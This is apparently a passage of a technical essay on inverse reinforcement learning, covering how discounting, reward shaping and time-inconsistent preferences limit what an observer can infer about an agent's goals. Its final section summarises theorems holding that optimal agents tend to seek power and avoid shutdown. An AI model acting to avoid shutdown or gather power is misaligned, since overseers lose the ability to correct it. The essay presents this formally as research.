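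In the example, γ₁ is 0.9 and High has a potential of 10. An agent that optimises the shaped reward at γ₂ = 0.99 gets an extra reward of (0.9 − 0.99) × 10 = −0.9 on every step that leads into High or stays there. The discounted total is −90, which lowers the value of S from 198 with the original rewards to 108. Q is still worth 109, so the agent picks Q instead of S.

The identity also holds at γ₂ = 1, the case that matters for averaging. The extra reward in High is then −1 per step, which lowers the gain of S and W from 2 to 1, so all three policies tie on gain. Q becomes the only Blackwell-optimal policy because its bias is 9 and S's is now 8.

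Because Φ can be any function of the state, choosing Φ = f/(γ₁ − γ₂) can add any function f of the next state to the reward at γ₂. Two rewards that an observer cannot tell apart at γ₁ can therefore lead to quite different behaviour at γ₂. For this reason, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a separate set of shaping transformations for each γ, and an observer who assumes the wrong γ can infer the wrong rewards.

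Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove a broader result for processes that always end within a fixed number of steps. It covers any rule for weighting future rewards, including hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. If two rules give different weights to the next step relative to the present one, then for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour under the first rule but different behaviour under the second. The result requires that the agent's action can change the probability of reaching at least one non-terminal state, which is true of nearly all environments.

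Their theorem covers average reward only when all episodes have the same length, because averaging then gives the same ranking as weighting every step equally. They describe average reward as an alternative to discounting rather than a form of it.

### What an average-reward agent reveals

There seems to be no published general theorem on which goals can explain the same behaviour in average-reward agents, but much of the answer follows from the definition of gain.

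When γ is 1, the shaping formula adds Φ(next) − Φ(present) to the reward at each step. After T steps, the added rewards total Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s_T is the state the agent has reached. This total is bounded in a finite MDP, so dividing it by T gives an average that approaches 0 as T grows. Undiscounted shaping therefore leaves the gain of every policy unchanged. For example, if High has a potential of 10, the reward at S on the first step is 10 instead of 0, while the reward at High remains 2.

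Adding a constant c to every reward also leaves the ranking unchanged, because it raises every gain by c. Under discounting, shaping already covers this change, because a potential of −c/(1−γ) in every state adds exactly c per step. But when γ is 1, a constant potential cancels out, as *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* notes, so shaping cannot produce the constant.

The reward in a state also does not affect the gain if the expected number of visits to that state is finite under every policy, as with Start. An observer who sees an average-reward agent pick W therefore cannot conclude that the agent values losing 5, or even that it loses 5.

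The words "under every policy" exclude states that the agent passes through briefly but could have stayed in. From the agent leaving such a state, the observer can infer that staying isn't better in the long run than what the agent does. Lowering the reward in that state would leave the agent's policy optimal, but raising it far enough would make staying the better choice.

For discounting agents, *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that adding a reward F preserves the optimal policies for every original reward R exactly when all policies are optimal under F alone. The same argument works for gain, because a policy's gain under R + F is its gain under R plus its gain under F. If F has the same gain under all policies, it cannot change their order. Otherwise, it changes which policies are optimal when R is 0 everywhere.

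When every policy keeps returning to every state, this leaves only a constant plus undiscounted shaping. To see why, suppose that all policies have a gain of c under F, and let h be the bias of one of them. For each action that this policy takes, the bias satisfies

F(s, a) = c + h(s) − E[h(next state)].

If some other action gave more or less reward than this formula, a policy that switched to that action would keep returning to the same state and taking it, so the policy's gain would differ from c. Every action must therefore satisfy the formula, which is a constant plus shaping with Φ = −h. As with discounting, one can still move reward between the possible outcomes of a single action.

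Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, used average-reward shaping for a different purpose: to speed up learning. They describe their method as the first shaping framework for average reward. Its potentials depend on both the state and the action, so the best policy for the shaped reward need not be best for the original one. To correct for this, the agent has to add the potential back when it chooses an action. Potentials that depend only on the state need no correction, because they change the value of every action in a state by the same amount. Agents learned faster with shaping than without it in three continuing tasks, including one with a simulated cleaning robot.

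### What a Blackwell-optimal agent reveals

Undiscounted shaping leaves gains unchanged, but it can change biases and so change which policy is Blackwell-optimal. By time T, the added rewards sum to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The time average of this sum approaches the policy's long-run average of Φ minus Φ(s₀). That difference is the change in the policy's bias, and it depends on which states the policy visits in the long run.

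In the original example, S and W both end up in High, so a potential of 10 there raises both biases by 10 and S's bias remains higher. Suppose instead that W leads to a separate state, Peak, which also gives a reward of 2 per step forever. If Peak has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of 0, W's first reward rises from −5 to 5 and its bias rises from −7 to 3, while S's bias stays at −2. Both policies still have a gain of 2, so both are still average-optimal, but W replaces S as the Blackwell-optimal policy.

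Under Blackwell optimality, far fewer added rewards are harmless for every original reward. By the argument from *Calculus on MDPs*, all policies must be Blackwell-optimal under the added reward alone, so they must have equal discounted values at every γ close to 1. If two discounted sums are equal over a range of γ, their corresponding terms are equal, so the expected added reward at each time step must be the same whatever the agent does. A constant meets this condition, but a bonus for entering Peak doesn't, since the agent can choose whether to go there.

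A Blackwell-optimal agent doesn't necessarily reveal more about its actual rewards. If it takes the stream and y is positive, x could still be anything. The restriction only matters for rewards that make policies tie on gain, where a small addition can decide the outcome. Boone and Tuynman prove a related result, that the order of the expansion at which a difference between two policies has an effect depends on whether the difference occurs in states the agent keeps visiting or in states it leaves for good. A repeated mistake lowers the gain, while a mistake the agent makes only a few times lowers the bias.

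An observer cannot learn an exchange rate between one-off and permanent rewards from an agent that maximises long-run average reward, because the agent would give up any finite one-off reward for a permanent extra reward.

### Explaining the same behaviour at another discount factor

One can also hold the behaviour fixed and look for a reward that explains it when γ changes. This is easy if rewards can depend on actions. One such reward is 1 for every action that the agent's policy picks and 0 for every other action. The policy then collects the largest possible reward at every step, so it is optimal at every γ, and under averaging and Blackwell optimality too. This reward only restates the agent's behaviour as its goal.

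If rewards can depend only on the state, this trick isn't available, but Turner's thesis proves that an explanation still exists at every discount factor between 0 and 1. Let V(s) be the optimal value of state s at γ. For another discount factor γ*, set

R′(s) = V(s) − γ* × (maximum over actions of E[V(next state)]).

Moving the last term to the other side gives V(s) = R′(s) + γ* × (maximum over actions of E[V(next state)]). This equation defines the optimal value of R′ at γ* and has only one solution, so V is that optimal value. In both problems, an action is optimal exactly when it gives the highest expected V at the next step, so they have the same optimal policies.

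In an example with two junctions, the agent can go from the first to Low or Toll, and from the second to Low or High. Toll leads to High, and the agent can never leave Low or High. The reward is 1 in Low, 2 in High and −20 in Toll. At γ = 0.9, Low is worth 10, High is worth 20, and Toll is worth −20 + 0.9 × 20 = −2. The agent therefore goes to Low from the first junction and to High from the second.

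For γ* = 0.99, the formula gives rewards of 0.1 in Low, 0.2 in High and −21.8 in Toll. The three states are still worth 10, 20 and −2, so a more patient agent with these rewards makes the same choices, and an observer who doesn't know γ cannot tell the two agents apart.

As γ* approaches 1, the rewards in Low and High both shrink towards 0, and at γ* = 1 they are equal. Turner's thesis leaves it as an open question whether the transfer also works at γ* = 1, where it defines the optimal policies as the limit when γ approaches 1. The junction example shows that it can fail:

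- If High pays more per step than Low, a sufficiently patient agent will go through Toll to reach it, however bad Toll is.
- If High and Low pay the same, the agent has no reason to prefer High at the second junction.
- If High pays less, the agent goes to Low from the second junction.

So no reward on states makes the observed policy uniquely Blackwell-optimal or uniquely average-optimal. An agent that strictly prefers High to Low, but won't accept a one-time loss of reward to get there, must be discounting. This inference depends on knowing that the rewards are on states, because a bonus for the action of turning towards High and a penalty for turning towards Toll would explain the same choices by a Blackwell-optimal agent.

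*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2023) describes all the combinations of reward and γ that fit an observed policy when rewards can depend on actions. For any γ between 0 and 1 and any choice of state values V(s), the reward for each action the agent takes must equal V(s) − γE[V(next state)], and the reward for any other action must be no higher than the same formula gives for that action. Some rewards therefore fit the policy for every γ.

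Xu and colleagues recommend learning γ together with the reward, by checking which combination best predicts unseen demonstrations. On four tasks with limited data, they found that a γ below the expert's often gave policies closer to the expert's. They attribute this to overfitting, arguing that a higher γ makes more policies optimal for some reward and so gives the algorithm more ways to fit noise.

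That explanation doesn't work with the set of rewards they define. They allow any reward function with a single best immediate action in each state, including the one that gives 1 for the observed action and 0 for the rest. Every deterministic policy is then optimal for some allowed reward at every γ, so the number of such policies cannot grow. The benefit they measured may still be real, but it must come from something else, perhaps the narrower set of rewards their algorithms search.

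### Inverse reinforcement learning with average reward

Most IRL methods assume that the agent discounts and that the observer knows γ. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with the Average Reward Criterion* (Wu, Ke and Wu, 2023) avoids choosing γ by assuming that the expert maximises its long-run average reward.

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, so Wu and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy to choose among them. The observer first picks some measurable features of each state and action, such as a robot's speed. The method then looks for the policy that acts most randomly among those with the same long-run average features as the expert. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the same calculation gives the weights. The algorithm alternates between improving its own policy for the current reward and adjusting the reward to favour the expert's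 behaviour over that of its own policy. Wu and colleagues prove that, apart from errors in estimating values, the algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to 1/ε² to get within ε of a point where the reward stops changing.

They tested the method on five simulated robots, against two existing IRL methods called IQ-Learn and f-IRL. The scores are averages over five runs:

| Robot | IQ-Learn | f-IRL | Wu and colleagues | Expert |
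|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1909 | 3083 | 3564 | 4115 |
| Half-Cheetah | 9132 | 11259 | 12634 | 15467 |
| Walker | 5155 | 5378 | 5423 | 5323 |
| Ant | 3486 | 5460 | 4053 | 5783 |
| Humanoid | 661 | 3580 | 7379 | 7137 |

The new method did best on every robot except Ant, though Wu and colleagues could not reproduce the competitive Humanoid result that IQ-Learn's creators reported. In two simpler tasks, balancing a pendulum and landing a spacecraft, their method also recovered the expert's true reward with less error than IQ-Learn (with γ set to 0.99).

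These results show that IRL can work without a discount factor, but not that averaging made the difference. The methods differ in much more than their time criterion, and Wu and colleagues don't report a discounted version of their algorithm.

The reward-recovery test has a further complication. For the kind of agent they assume, the logarithm of the probability of an action equals

reward − gain + E[V(next state)] − V(present state),

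where V is the average-reward counterpart of a state's value. Two rewards that produce the same probabilities can therefore differ by a constant and by undiscounted shaping. The error measure is the largest difference between the true and inferred rewards minus the smallest, so it ignores a constant but counts shaping as an error. Behaviour alone cannot bring this error down to zero. A low score must also depend on how the algorithm represents rewards and searches among them.

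The method also assumes that under every policy the agent settles into a single long-run pattern, wherever it starts, and spends a positive share of its time in every state. No state is then visited only briefly, which removes the largest gap in what an average-reward agent's behaviour reveals. But the assumption excludes the example of Q, S and W, and any environment where the agent can enter a terminal state and never leave. Wu and colleagues list weaker versions of the assumption as future work.

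*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to large populations in which each agent responds to the behaviour of the whole group. In simulations of malware spreading through a network and of consumers choosing products, the recovered policies closely matched the experts'. The method also requires every policy to settle into a long-run pattern that doesn't depend on the starting state. With discounting, the long-run quantities would have been well defined without that assumption.

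## How wrong do inferred goals become if the observer assumes the wrong discounting?

In general, an agent's behaviour doesn't reveal its discount factor γ, so an observer who assumes the wrong γ can't use that behaviour to correct the mistake. Economists have known this since Rust's work in 1994, and Magnac and Thesmar gave the result its usual form in 2002.

In this model, each action's reward includes a random shock that only the agent sees, so the agent's choices look partly random to the observer. Suppose the observer knows the probability of every choice in every state and fixes the reward of one action at 0 in every state, which removes the ambiguity from potential shaping. Then for every discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1, exactly one reward function reproduces the observed choices.

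Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show how to construct a reward that fits the observed choices for any discount factor γ, so choice data alone cannot rule out any value of γ. The choice probabilities give the difference in value between each action and a reference action, and how much more valuable it is to choose freely than to have to take the reference action. For a given γ, the observer can use these to calculate the value of the reference action in each state, and then the value of every other action. Subtracting γ times the expected future value from an action's value leaves its reward. Applied economists usually fix γ at a plausible value, such as 0.95.

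### Changing the future but not the present

One solution is to find something that changes the agent's future without changing its present rewards. The assumption that present rewards stay the same is called an exclusion restriction.

Suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 chooses between a prize of x now and a reward of y at every later step. If x = 5, y = 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the later rewards have a discounted value of 9, so the log-odds of choosing them are 9 − 5 = 4. An observer who sees only these log-odds cannot recover γ, because x = 5, y = 9 and γ = 0.5 give the same log-odds.

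Now suppose the observer can add a risk that the stream ends before each step, and tells the agent about it. With a risk of 10%, the agent values the stream as if γ were 0.81, and with a risk of 20%, as if γ were 0.72. The log-odds fall from 4 with no added risk to −0.74 at 10% and −2.43 at 20%, so the first drop is 2.8 times the second. In general, this ratio is (1 − 0.8γ)/(1 − γ), which doesn't depend on x or y and equals 2.8 only at γ = 0.9. The observer can therefore infer γ from the ratio, and then work out x and y.

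Abbring and Daljord study the general case, in which an action has the same immediate reward in two states but leads to different futures. Any difference in how often the agent chooses that action must then come from the future, which gives an equation for γ. But the equation can have more than one solution, because an impatient agent facing a large change in its future can react just like a patient agent facing a small one. In an example with three states and two actions, γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95 both fit, but they imply different rewards. In the two states where the first action is assumed to have the same reward, that reward is about 0.08 higher than the reference action's if γ is 0.34, and about 0.28 higher if γ is 0.95.

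Under mild conditions, only finitely many solutions for the discount factor lie below any fixed cutoff under 1. Abbring and Daljord don't rule out infinitely many solutions that approach 1, so the method's guarantee is weakest for very patient agents.

In some problems, the equation for γ has a single solution. Rust's best-known study is an example. It concerned Harold Zurcher, who managed a fleet of buses and had to decide when to replace their engines. Replacing an engine resets its mileage to zero, so what happens afterwards doesn't depend on the old mileage. This makes the equation linear in γ. The observer still has to assume that there are two mileages at which running the bus costs the same today, which Abbring and Daljord call questionable for Zurcher's buses.

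They find a more plausible restriction in a study of prescription drug insurance under Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. The restriction is that a drug's benefit to a patient doesn't depend on how much the patient has already spent. Patients paid 25% of their drug costs while their total spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. A patient who cares only about the present cuts back after reaching $2,510, while one who looks ahead cuts back earlier.

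A model with an exclusion restriction can be inconsistent with the data, unlike the unrestricted model. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey, notes that applied studies have usually added further assumptions to determine γ, such as a specific formula for the payoffs.

### Observing the same goals under two discount factors

Even when the observer knows γ, potential shaping leaves the reward ambiguous. Skalse and Abate report that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied how combining observations from several environments reduces this ambiguity. The shaping formula shows why a second discount factor also reduces it.

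Suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent acts on the same rewards, first with discount factor γ₁ and then with γ₂, and the observer knows both. Any change to the reward that fits both sets of choices must be potential shaping at γ₁, with some potential Φ, and also at γ₂, with some potential Ψ. Setting the two forms equal gives, for every state and action,

E[γ₁Φ(next state) − γ₂Ψ(next state)] = Φ(present state) − Ψ(present state).

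The right-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so the left-hand side can't either. If the agent has enough control over where it goes, this requires γ₁Φ − γ₂Ψ to be the same in every state. Φ and Ψ must then be constant, and the only remaining ambiguity is a constant added to every reward.

In the example of Q, S and W, the original and shaped rewards lead to the same choices at γ = 0.9 but different choices at γ = 0.99, so an observer who saw the choices at both values of γ could tell the two rewards apart.

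An observer can rarely change an agent's patience, but can get the same effect by adding a risk that the process ends, as with the prize and the stream. This works if the agent understands the risk and gets nothing after the end.

### When a small error in γ matters

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proved that if an observer assumes the wrong discount factor γ, the inferred reward is no longer guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true one. It also suggested that the results would presumably be similar if γ was nearly right, but the same two researchers, Skalse and Abate, later proved that this doesn't hold in general. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measures how far the inferred reward can be from the true one.

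Measuring how wrong an inferred goal is requires a distance between reward functions that ignores differences with no effect on behaviour. For example, doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the ranking of policies. The STARC distance first simplifies each reward function. Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action, can turn a reward function into many equivalent ones, and STARC takes the one whose squared rewards have the smallest sum. It then scales both simplified functions to length 1 and takes half the straight-line distance between them. The result is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies identically, and 1 if they rank them in the opposite order.

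Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model ε-robust to another if an observer who uses the first model, while the agent follows the second, always infers a reward within a distance ε of the true one. (The definition also requires that the observer does this well when the model is right, that the agent never behaves in a way the model calls impossible, and that the two models differ.)

Skalse and Abate's Theorem 4 covers every behavioural model whose predictions at a given γ do not change under potential shaping at that γ, including models of optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy agents. If the assumed γ differs from the true one at all, such a model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. This holds in every environment where the agent's choice affects where it goes next in at least one state, whichever discount factor one uses to measure the distance. A distance of 0.5 is a large error,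 corresponding to an angle of 60 degrees between the rewards. Skalse and Abate describe such rewards as nearly orthogonal, which overstates the error a little, since a right angle gives a distance of about 0.71.

The cause is that the reward is shaped with one discount factor and optimised with another. The resulting mismatch is proportional to both the gap between the two discount factors and the potential. Because the potential can be as large as we like, the mismatch can be large even when the gap is small.

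Suppose the agent's γ is 0.9 and its rewards are as before, except that entering High with S gives a reward of 900 and every later step there gives −98. S is worth 900 − 9 × 98 = 18, as with the original rewards, so the agent still prefers Q by 1. The observer assumes γ = 0.901, learns from the agent's choice frequencies that the agent values Q at 1 more than S, and knows every reward except the one for each later step in High. At γ = 0.901, a reward of 1 on every later step is worth 9.101 instead of 9, so the observer infers a reward of −96.9 per step.

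That estimate is only about 1% off. But at the agent's true γ, the estimate makes S worth 900 − 9 × 96.9 = 27.9, well above Q's 19. An assistant that relied on that value would choose S for an agent that prefers Q.

With the original rewards, the same mistake does almost no harm. The observer infers that High gives a reward of 1.99 per step instead of 2, which makes S worth 17.9, and Q is still worth more. The observer errs in the first case because S combines a large gain with a long series of losses that nearly cancels it, so a slight change in how the losses add up can reverse the choice. Loans have this structure, and many investments have it with the signs reversed.

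The theorem is therefore about the worst case, since a single pair of reward functions is enough to break robustness even if the observer would do well with most others. Skalse and Abate suggest limiting the set of possible rewards to exclude such pairs, but the observer then has to be sure that the true reward is still in the set. The earlier paper gives an example in which only one transition has a reward, and argues that γ then has no effect on which policies are optimal. This is right for deterministic environments, but the choice between a gamble and a safe route described above shows that it can fail when outcomes involve chance.

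The standard is also very strict. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann-rational one, is robust to arbitrarily small changes in the observed policy. Even an observer with exactly the right γ has no worst-case guarantee if they estimate the policy from a finite sample or are slightly wrong about the environment's transition probabilities. An error about β is harmless, because the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly. Theorem 4 is therefore a good reason not to trust an inferred reward just because γ is approximately right, but it doesn't establish how large the error usually is.

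### When the wrong γ improves imitation

If the aim is only to copy the agent, a wrong γ can even help. Xu and colleagues tested this on four tasks in which the expert's true discount factor was 0.99:

- Gridworld-simple, a 10 × 10 grid with 4 randomly placed goals
- Gridworld-hard, a 15 × 15 grid with 6 goals
- Objectworld-linear, where rewards are a linear function of the features of nearby objects
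- Objectworld-nonlinear, where that function is nonlinear

They generated ten environments for each task and varied the number of observed choices. In each case they drew 20 candidate discount factors at random between 0 and 0.99, inferred a reward with each from 80% of the data, and kept the candidate that best predicted the other 20%. They did this with two IRL methods, one based on linear programming and one on maximum entropy. The score was the number of states in which the resulting policy chose a different action from the expert.

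In all four tasks and with every amount of data, the selected discount factor gave fewer errors than the true value of 0.99. It also did about as well as the best candidate, which Xu and colleagues identified by checking every state. They didn't try any value above 0.99, so the finding that the best candidate was below the true value is partly a result of the design. This limitation doesn't affect the finding that the selected factor gave fewer errors than 0.99.

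Their explanation rests on a theorem about how much value the expert would lose by following the inferred policy. Let γ₀ be the true discount factor, γ̂ the assumed one, N the number of observed choices and R the largest possible reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

[2R/(1−γ̂)²] × √[log(|S| × |Π| / 2δ) / 2N] + R(γ₀ − γ̂) / [(1−γ₀)(1−γ̂)],

where |S| is the number of states and |Π| is the number of policies that are optimal at γ̂ for some allowed reward. The first part is the error from having limited data, and it grows as γ̂ rises. The second is the cost of planning with the wrong discount factor, and it falls to zero as γ̂ approaches γ₀. A value in between can therefore give the lowest total.

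But the bound is too loose to explain the results. Rewards lie between 0 and R, so at γ₀ = 0.99 no policy can lose more than 100R. With 100 states, 100 observed choices, δ = 0.05 and the generous assumption that |Π| is 1, the bound is lowest at γ̂ ≈ 0.26, where it guarantees only that the loss is below about 99.3R.

A simpler explanation is that a low γ̂ reduces the effect of mistakes about distant rewards. A wrongly inferred reward 20 steps away counts for 82% of its full value when γ̂ is 0.99, but only about 1% when γ̂ is 0.8. With few observations, most of the inferred rewards are little better than guesses, so giving less weight to the distant ones may improve the agent's actions more than the wrong horizon worsens them.

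This explanation is incomplete, because it suggests that the best γ̂ should be lowest when data are scarcest. The best γ̂ was high with the least data, fell with a moderate amount and rose again with more. Xu and colleagues suggest that when very few states have been observed, a high γ̂ helps carry information from them to neighbouring states.

Their experiments measured whether the inferred policy matched the expert's actions, not whether the inferred reward was accurate. An inaccurate reward can still reproduce the expert's actions. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 turns down a prize of 50 for a stream of 1 per step. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 can explain this choice by inferring that the prize is worth 5, a tenth of its true value. If the stream lasts only 20 steps, it is worth about 18 to the agent, so the agent will take the prize. The observer values the shorter stream at about 7.9,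 which is more than 5, and wrongly predicts that the agent will choose the stream.

### Agents whose preferences change over time

So far both the agent and the observer have used constant discount factors. Experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting, which can make an agent abandon its own plans, fits people's choices better. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a person who is thinking of joining a gym. A reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1+t). Buying a membership gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and the benefit one step after that is 30. The person can also go home at either stage, for a reward of 0.

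At the start, the full plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1,

so it is better than going home. After the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1,

so going home is now better. What the person will do depends on how they deal with this conflict, and Skalse and Abate define three types of agent:

- A **resolute** agent sticks to the plan that was best at the start. It buys the membership and exercises.
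- A **naïve** agent makes the plan that looks best now and takes its first step, without foreseeing that it will change its mind. It buys the membership and goes home.
- A **sophisticated** agent predicts its own later choices and takes the best action given those. It knows that it wouldn't exercise, so it never buys the membership.

With a constant discount factor, all three types behave like an ordinary optimal agent.

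Skalse and Abate then examine what can be inferred from each type of agent's choices when the agents make Boltzmann-type errors. Their theorems apply only to episodic environments, in which every policy reaches the terminal state within some fixed number of steps. In other environments, hyperbolic values can be infinite, because the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have no finite sum. The theorems also don't cover average reward, except when all episodes have the same length.

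By Theorem 6, a sophisticated agent's choices determine its reward up to changes that shift the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, where those values take the agent's later choices into account. Theorem 7 gives the same result for a naïve agent, with values that assume it will stick to its current plan. Both kinds of change are closely related to potential shaping, but the changed rewards have no simple formula and must be computed by working backwards from the end of the process. Skalse and Abate have no matching theorem for resolute agents, whose choices in a given state can depend on the date.

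Theorems 8 and 9 are about using the inferred reward with a different discount rule. They apply to any of the three types, and the type can change along with the rule. Under Theorem 8, if two rules differ at any delay up to |S| − 1 steps, there is an episodic environment in which every reward function has a counterpart that gives the same behaviour under the first rule but different behaviour under the second. Theorem 9 is the earlier result that this happens in nearly all episodic environments if d(1)/d(0) differs between the two rules, where d(t) is the weight on a reward t steps away. If the second rule is ordinary discounting at γ, the condition is that the first rule's d(1)/d(0) is not γ.

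For the weights 1/(1+t), this ratio is 1/2, so Theorem 9 covers a switch to any constant discount factor except 0.5. The two rules still differ at 0.5, because a reward two steps away has weight 1/3 under the first and 1/4 under the second. With γ = 0.5, the gym plan is worth −1 − 8 + 7.5 = −1.5, so the person stays at home.

### Mistaking a biased agent for a consistent one

These theorems assume that the observer inferring the agent's reward knows how the agent discounts. Skalse and Abate leave to future work the case where the observer assumes the wrong rule from the beginning. The gym example gives some idea of what can happen then. Suppose the observer knows both costs and wants to infer the benefit B, which is really 30.

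| Agent | What the observer sees | Inference with the right model | Inference assuming γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Buys and exercises | B ≥ 27 | B ≥ 19.0 |
| Naïve | Buys and goes home | 27 ≤ B ≤ 32 | No value of B fits |
| Sophisticated | Stays at home | B ≤ 32 | B ≤ 19.0 |

The observer who assumes γ = 0.9 greatly underestimates how much the sophisticated agent would benefit from exercise. The naïve agent pays for a membership and then goes home, which no agent with a constant discount factor would do. The observer therefore has to treat one of those choices as a mistake, or conclude that the agent enjoys owning a membership.

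An observer with the right model learns more about B from the naïve agent than from the other two. Buying the membership shows that B is at least 27, and going home shows that it is at most 32. A consistent agent gives only one of these bounds.

Several researchers have built biases into the observer's model by hand. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) and Chan, Critch and Dragan (2019) as examples. The title of the second paper, *Irrationality can help reward inference*, fits the naïve agent well. Both papers consider hyperbolic discounting, but Skalse and Abate note that neither formally works out how much of the reward its methods can recover. The gym example suggests that they could recover quite a lot if the observer assumes the right type of agent and the right weights.

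Learning the bias from the same data is harder. Skalse and Abate cite Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), who showed that an observer cannot learn both the reward and the behavioural model from a single data set just by favouring the simplest combination of the two.

Economists have tried to identify the bias with exclusion restrictions. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) studies sophisticated agents who weight rewards by 1, bδ, bδ², bδ³ and so on, where δ is an ordinary discount factor and b, if below 1, further reduces the weight on all later rewards. Without restrictions, every combination of b and δ fits the data with some reward function, just as every γ does for consistent agents. Two exclusion restrictions usually narrow these combinations to a finite number.

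In practice, though, the data determine the product bδ much more precisely than b or δ separately. For example, b = 0.7 with δ = 0.95 and b = 0.75 with δ = 0.887 give the next step almost the same weight, about 0.665. The step after that gets 0.63 in the first case and 0.59 in the second, a small difference to detect in noisy choices. Abbring and colleagues find the same problem in simulations of a three-period model, even though unlimited data would identify both numbers exactly in that model.

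They recommend looking for behaviour that only a biased agent would show, such as a preference reversal, like the earlier one between $100 and $110, or paying to restrict its own future choices. In the gym example, the sophisticated agent would pay up to 1 at the start for a contract that forced it to exercise. An agent with a constant discount factor would pay nothing, because it expects to carry out its plan anyway. Abbring and colleagues knew of no study that had formally used this willingness to pay to identify an agent's discounting.

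## Which power-seeking theorems need an undiscounted agent?

An observer who has never seen an agent act can't infer its goal, but can still ask what most goals would lead it to do. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some actions, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, are useful for most goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned parts of this thesis into theorems about optimal policies in MDPs. Philosophers are still debating these theorems, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes the main one as among the most recent and detailed of its kind.

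The 2020 version of the work covers deterministic environments in which each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. The final version, from 2021, allows randomness in the environment and almost any distribution of rewards. Some of its theorems hold at every discount factor γ, but those supporting its conclusion about shutdown assume that the agent maximises average reward.

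### An environment with eight states

The final version explains its theorems with a small deterministic environment. With simpler labels than the paper's, it looks like this:

- From Hub, the agent can go to Off, L0 or R0.
- Off is a terminal state.
- L0 leads to L1 or L2. In L1 the agent can stay or move to L2, but from L2 it has to go back to L1.
- R0 leads to R1 or R2. In each of these the agent can stay or move to the other.

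The right side offers everything the left side does, plus the option of staying in R2. Rewards belong to states, not actions.

As before, a policy's visit distribution counts its discounted visits to each state. An agent that starts in L1 and stays there makes 1/(1−γ) visits to L1. If it instead alternates between L1 and L2, it makes 1/(1−γ²) visits to L1 and γ/(1−γ²) to L2. The policy's value is the sum, over all states, of visits times reward. The set of visit distributions available from a state therefore describes everything the agent can do from there, whatever its goal.

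### How POWER is defined

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it, they draw a reward function R at random, take the optimal value V* of a state s, and average over the draws:

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and gets that reward whatever it does. The remaining rewards start one step later, so dividing by γ undoes one step of discounting. Their weights then sum to 1/(1−γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by 1−γ turns the total into a weighted average of the rewards, so POWER stays finite. In the limit γ = 1, POWER is the expected gain of the best policy.

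Suppose each state's reward is an independent, uniform draw between 0 and 1. Off has a POWER of 1/2, the expected value of one draw. R1 has a POWER of 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two draws, because the agent can stay in whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward. L1 has a POWER of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.588 at γ = 0.9. This is lower than R1's because an agent that prefers L2 can only be there every other step.

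These numbers depend on the distribution. If the agent's goal is certain to give a reward of 1 in Off and 0 everywhere else, Off has the most POWER of any state. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a way to say that R1 usually has more POWER than Off without choosing a distribution.

### What "most" means

Their solution is to count permutations. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made by reassigning its rewards among the states. With eight states and eight different rewards, the orbit has 40,320 members.

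A claim such as "going right is better than going left" holds for most reward functions, in the paper's sense, if, in every orbit, right is better for at least as many members as left is, ignoring ties.

This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", since an even split is enough. Suppose a reward function gives 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere. Its orbit has eight members. Three put the reward on the left, three put it on the right, one puts it in Off, and one puts it in Hub, where it doesn't affect the choice.

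If the reward is 1 in two states, the orbit has 28 members. At γ = 0.9, going right is the only optimal choice for 10 of them, going left for 8, and going to Off for 7. For the other 3, left and right are both optimal. The totals are the same at γ = 0.3, but the optimal choice is different for some members. An agent at γ = 0.3 prefers a single early visit to L0 over a permanent stay in R1 that starts one step later, while an agent at γ = 0.9 prefers the stay.

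A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, made up of the distributions produced by permuting which state gets which reward in every draw. If the rewards are independent and identically distributed, permuting them leaves the distribution unchanged. The orbit then has only one member, so a claim that holds for "most" distributions in the orbit holds for that one.

Counting gives every permutation the same weight, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be much more likely than others in practice, since designers try to specify good rewards. They also point out that most distributions may give Off less POWER than L1, and most may give L1 less than R1, without most of them doing both.

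### The permutation argument

To see why left can never have the higher count, suppose that going left is worth more than going right under some reward function R. Let R′ be R with the rewards of L0 and R0 swapped, and likewise those of L1 and R1, and of L2 and R2.
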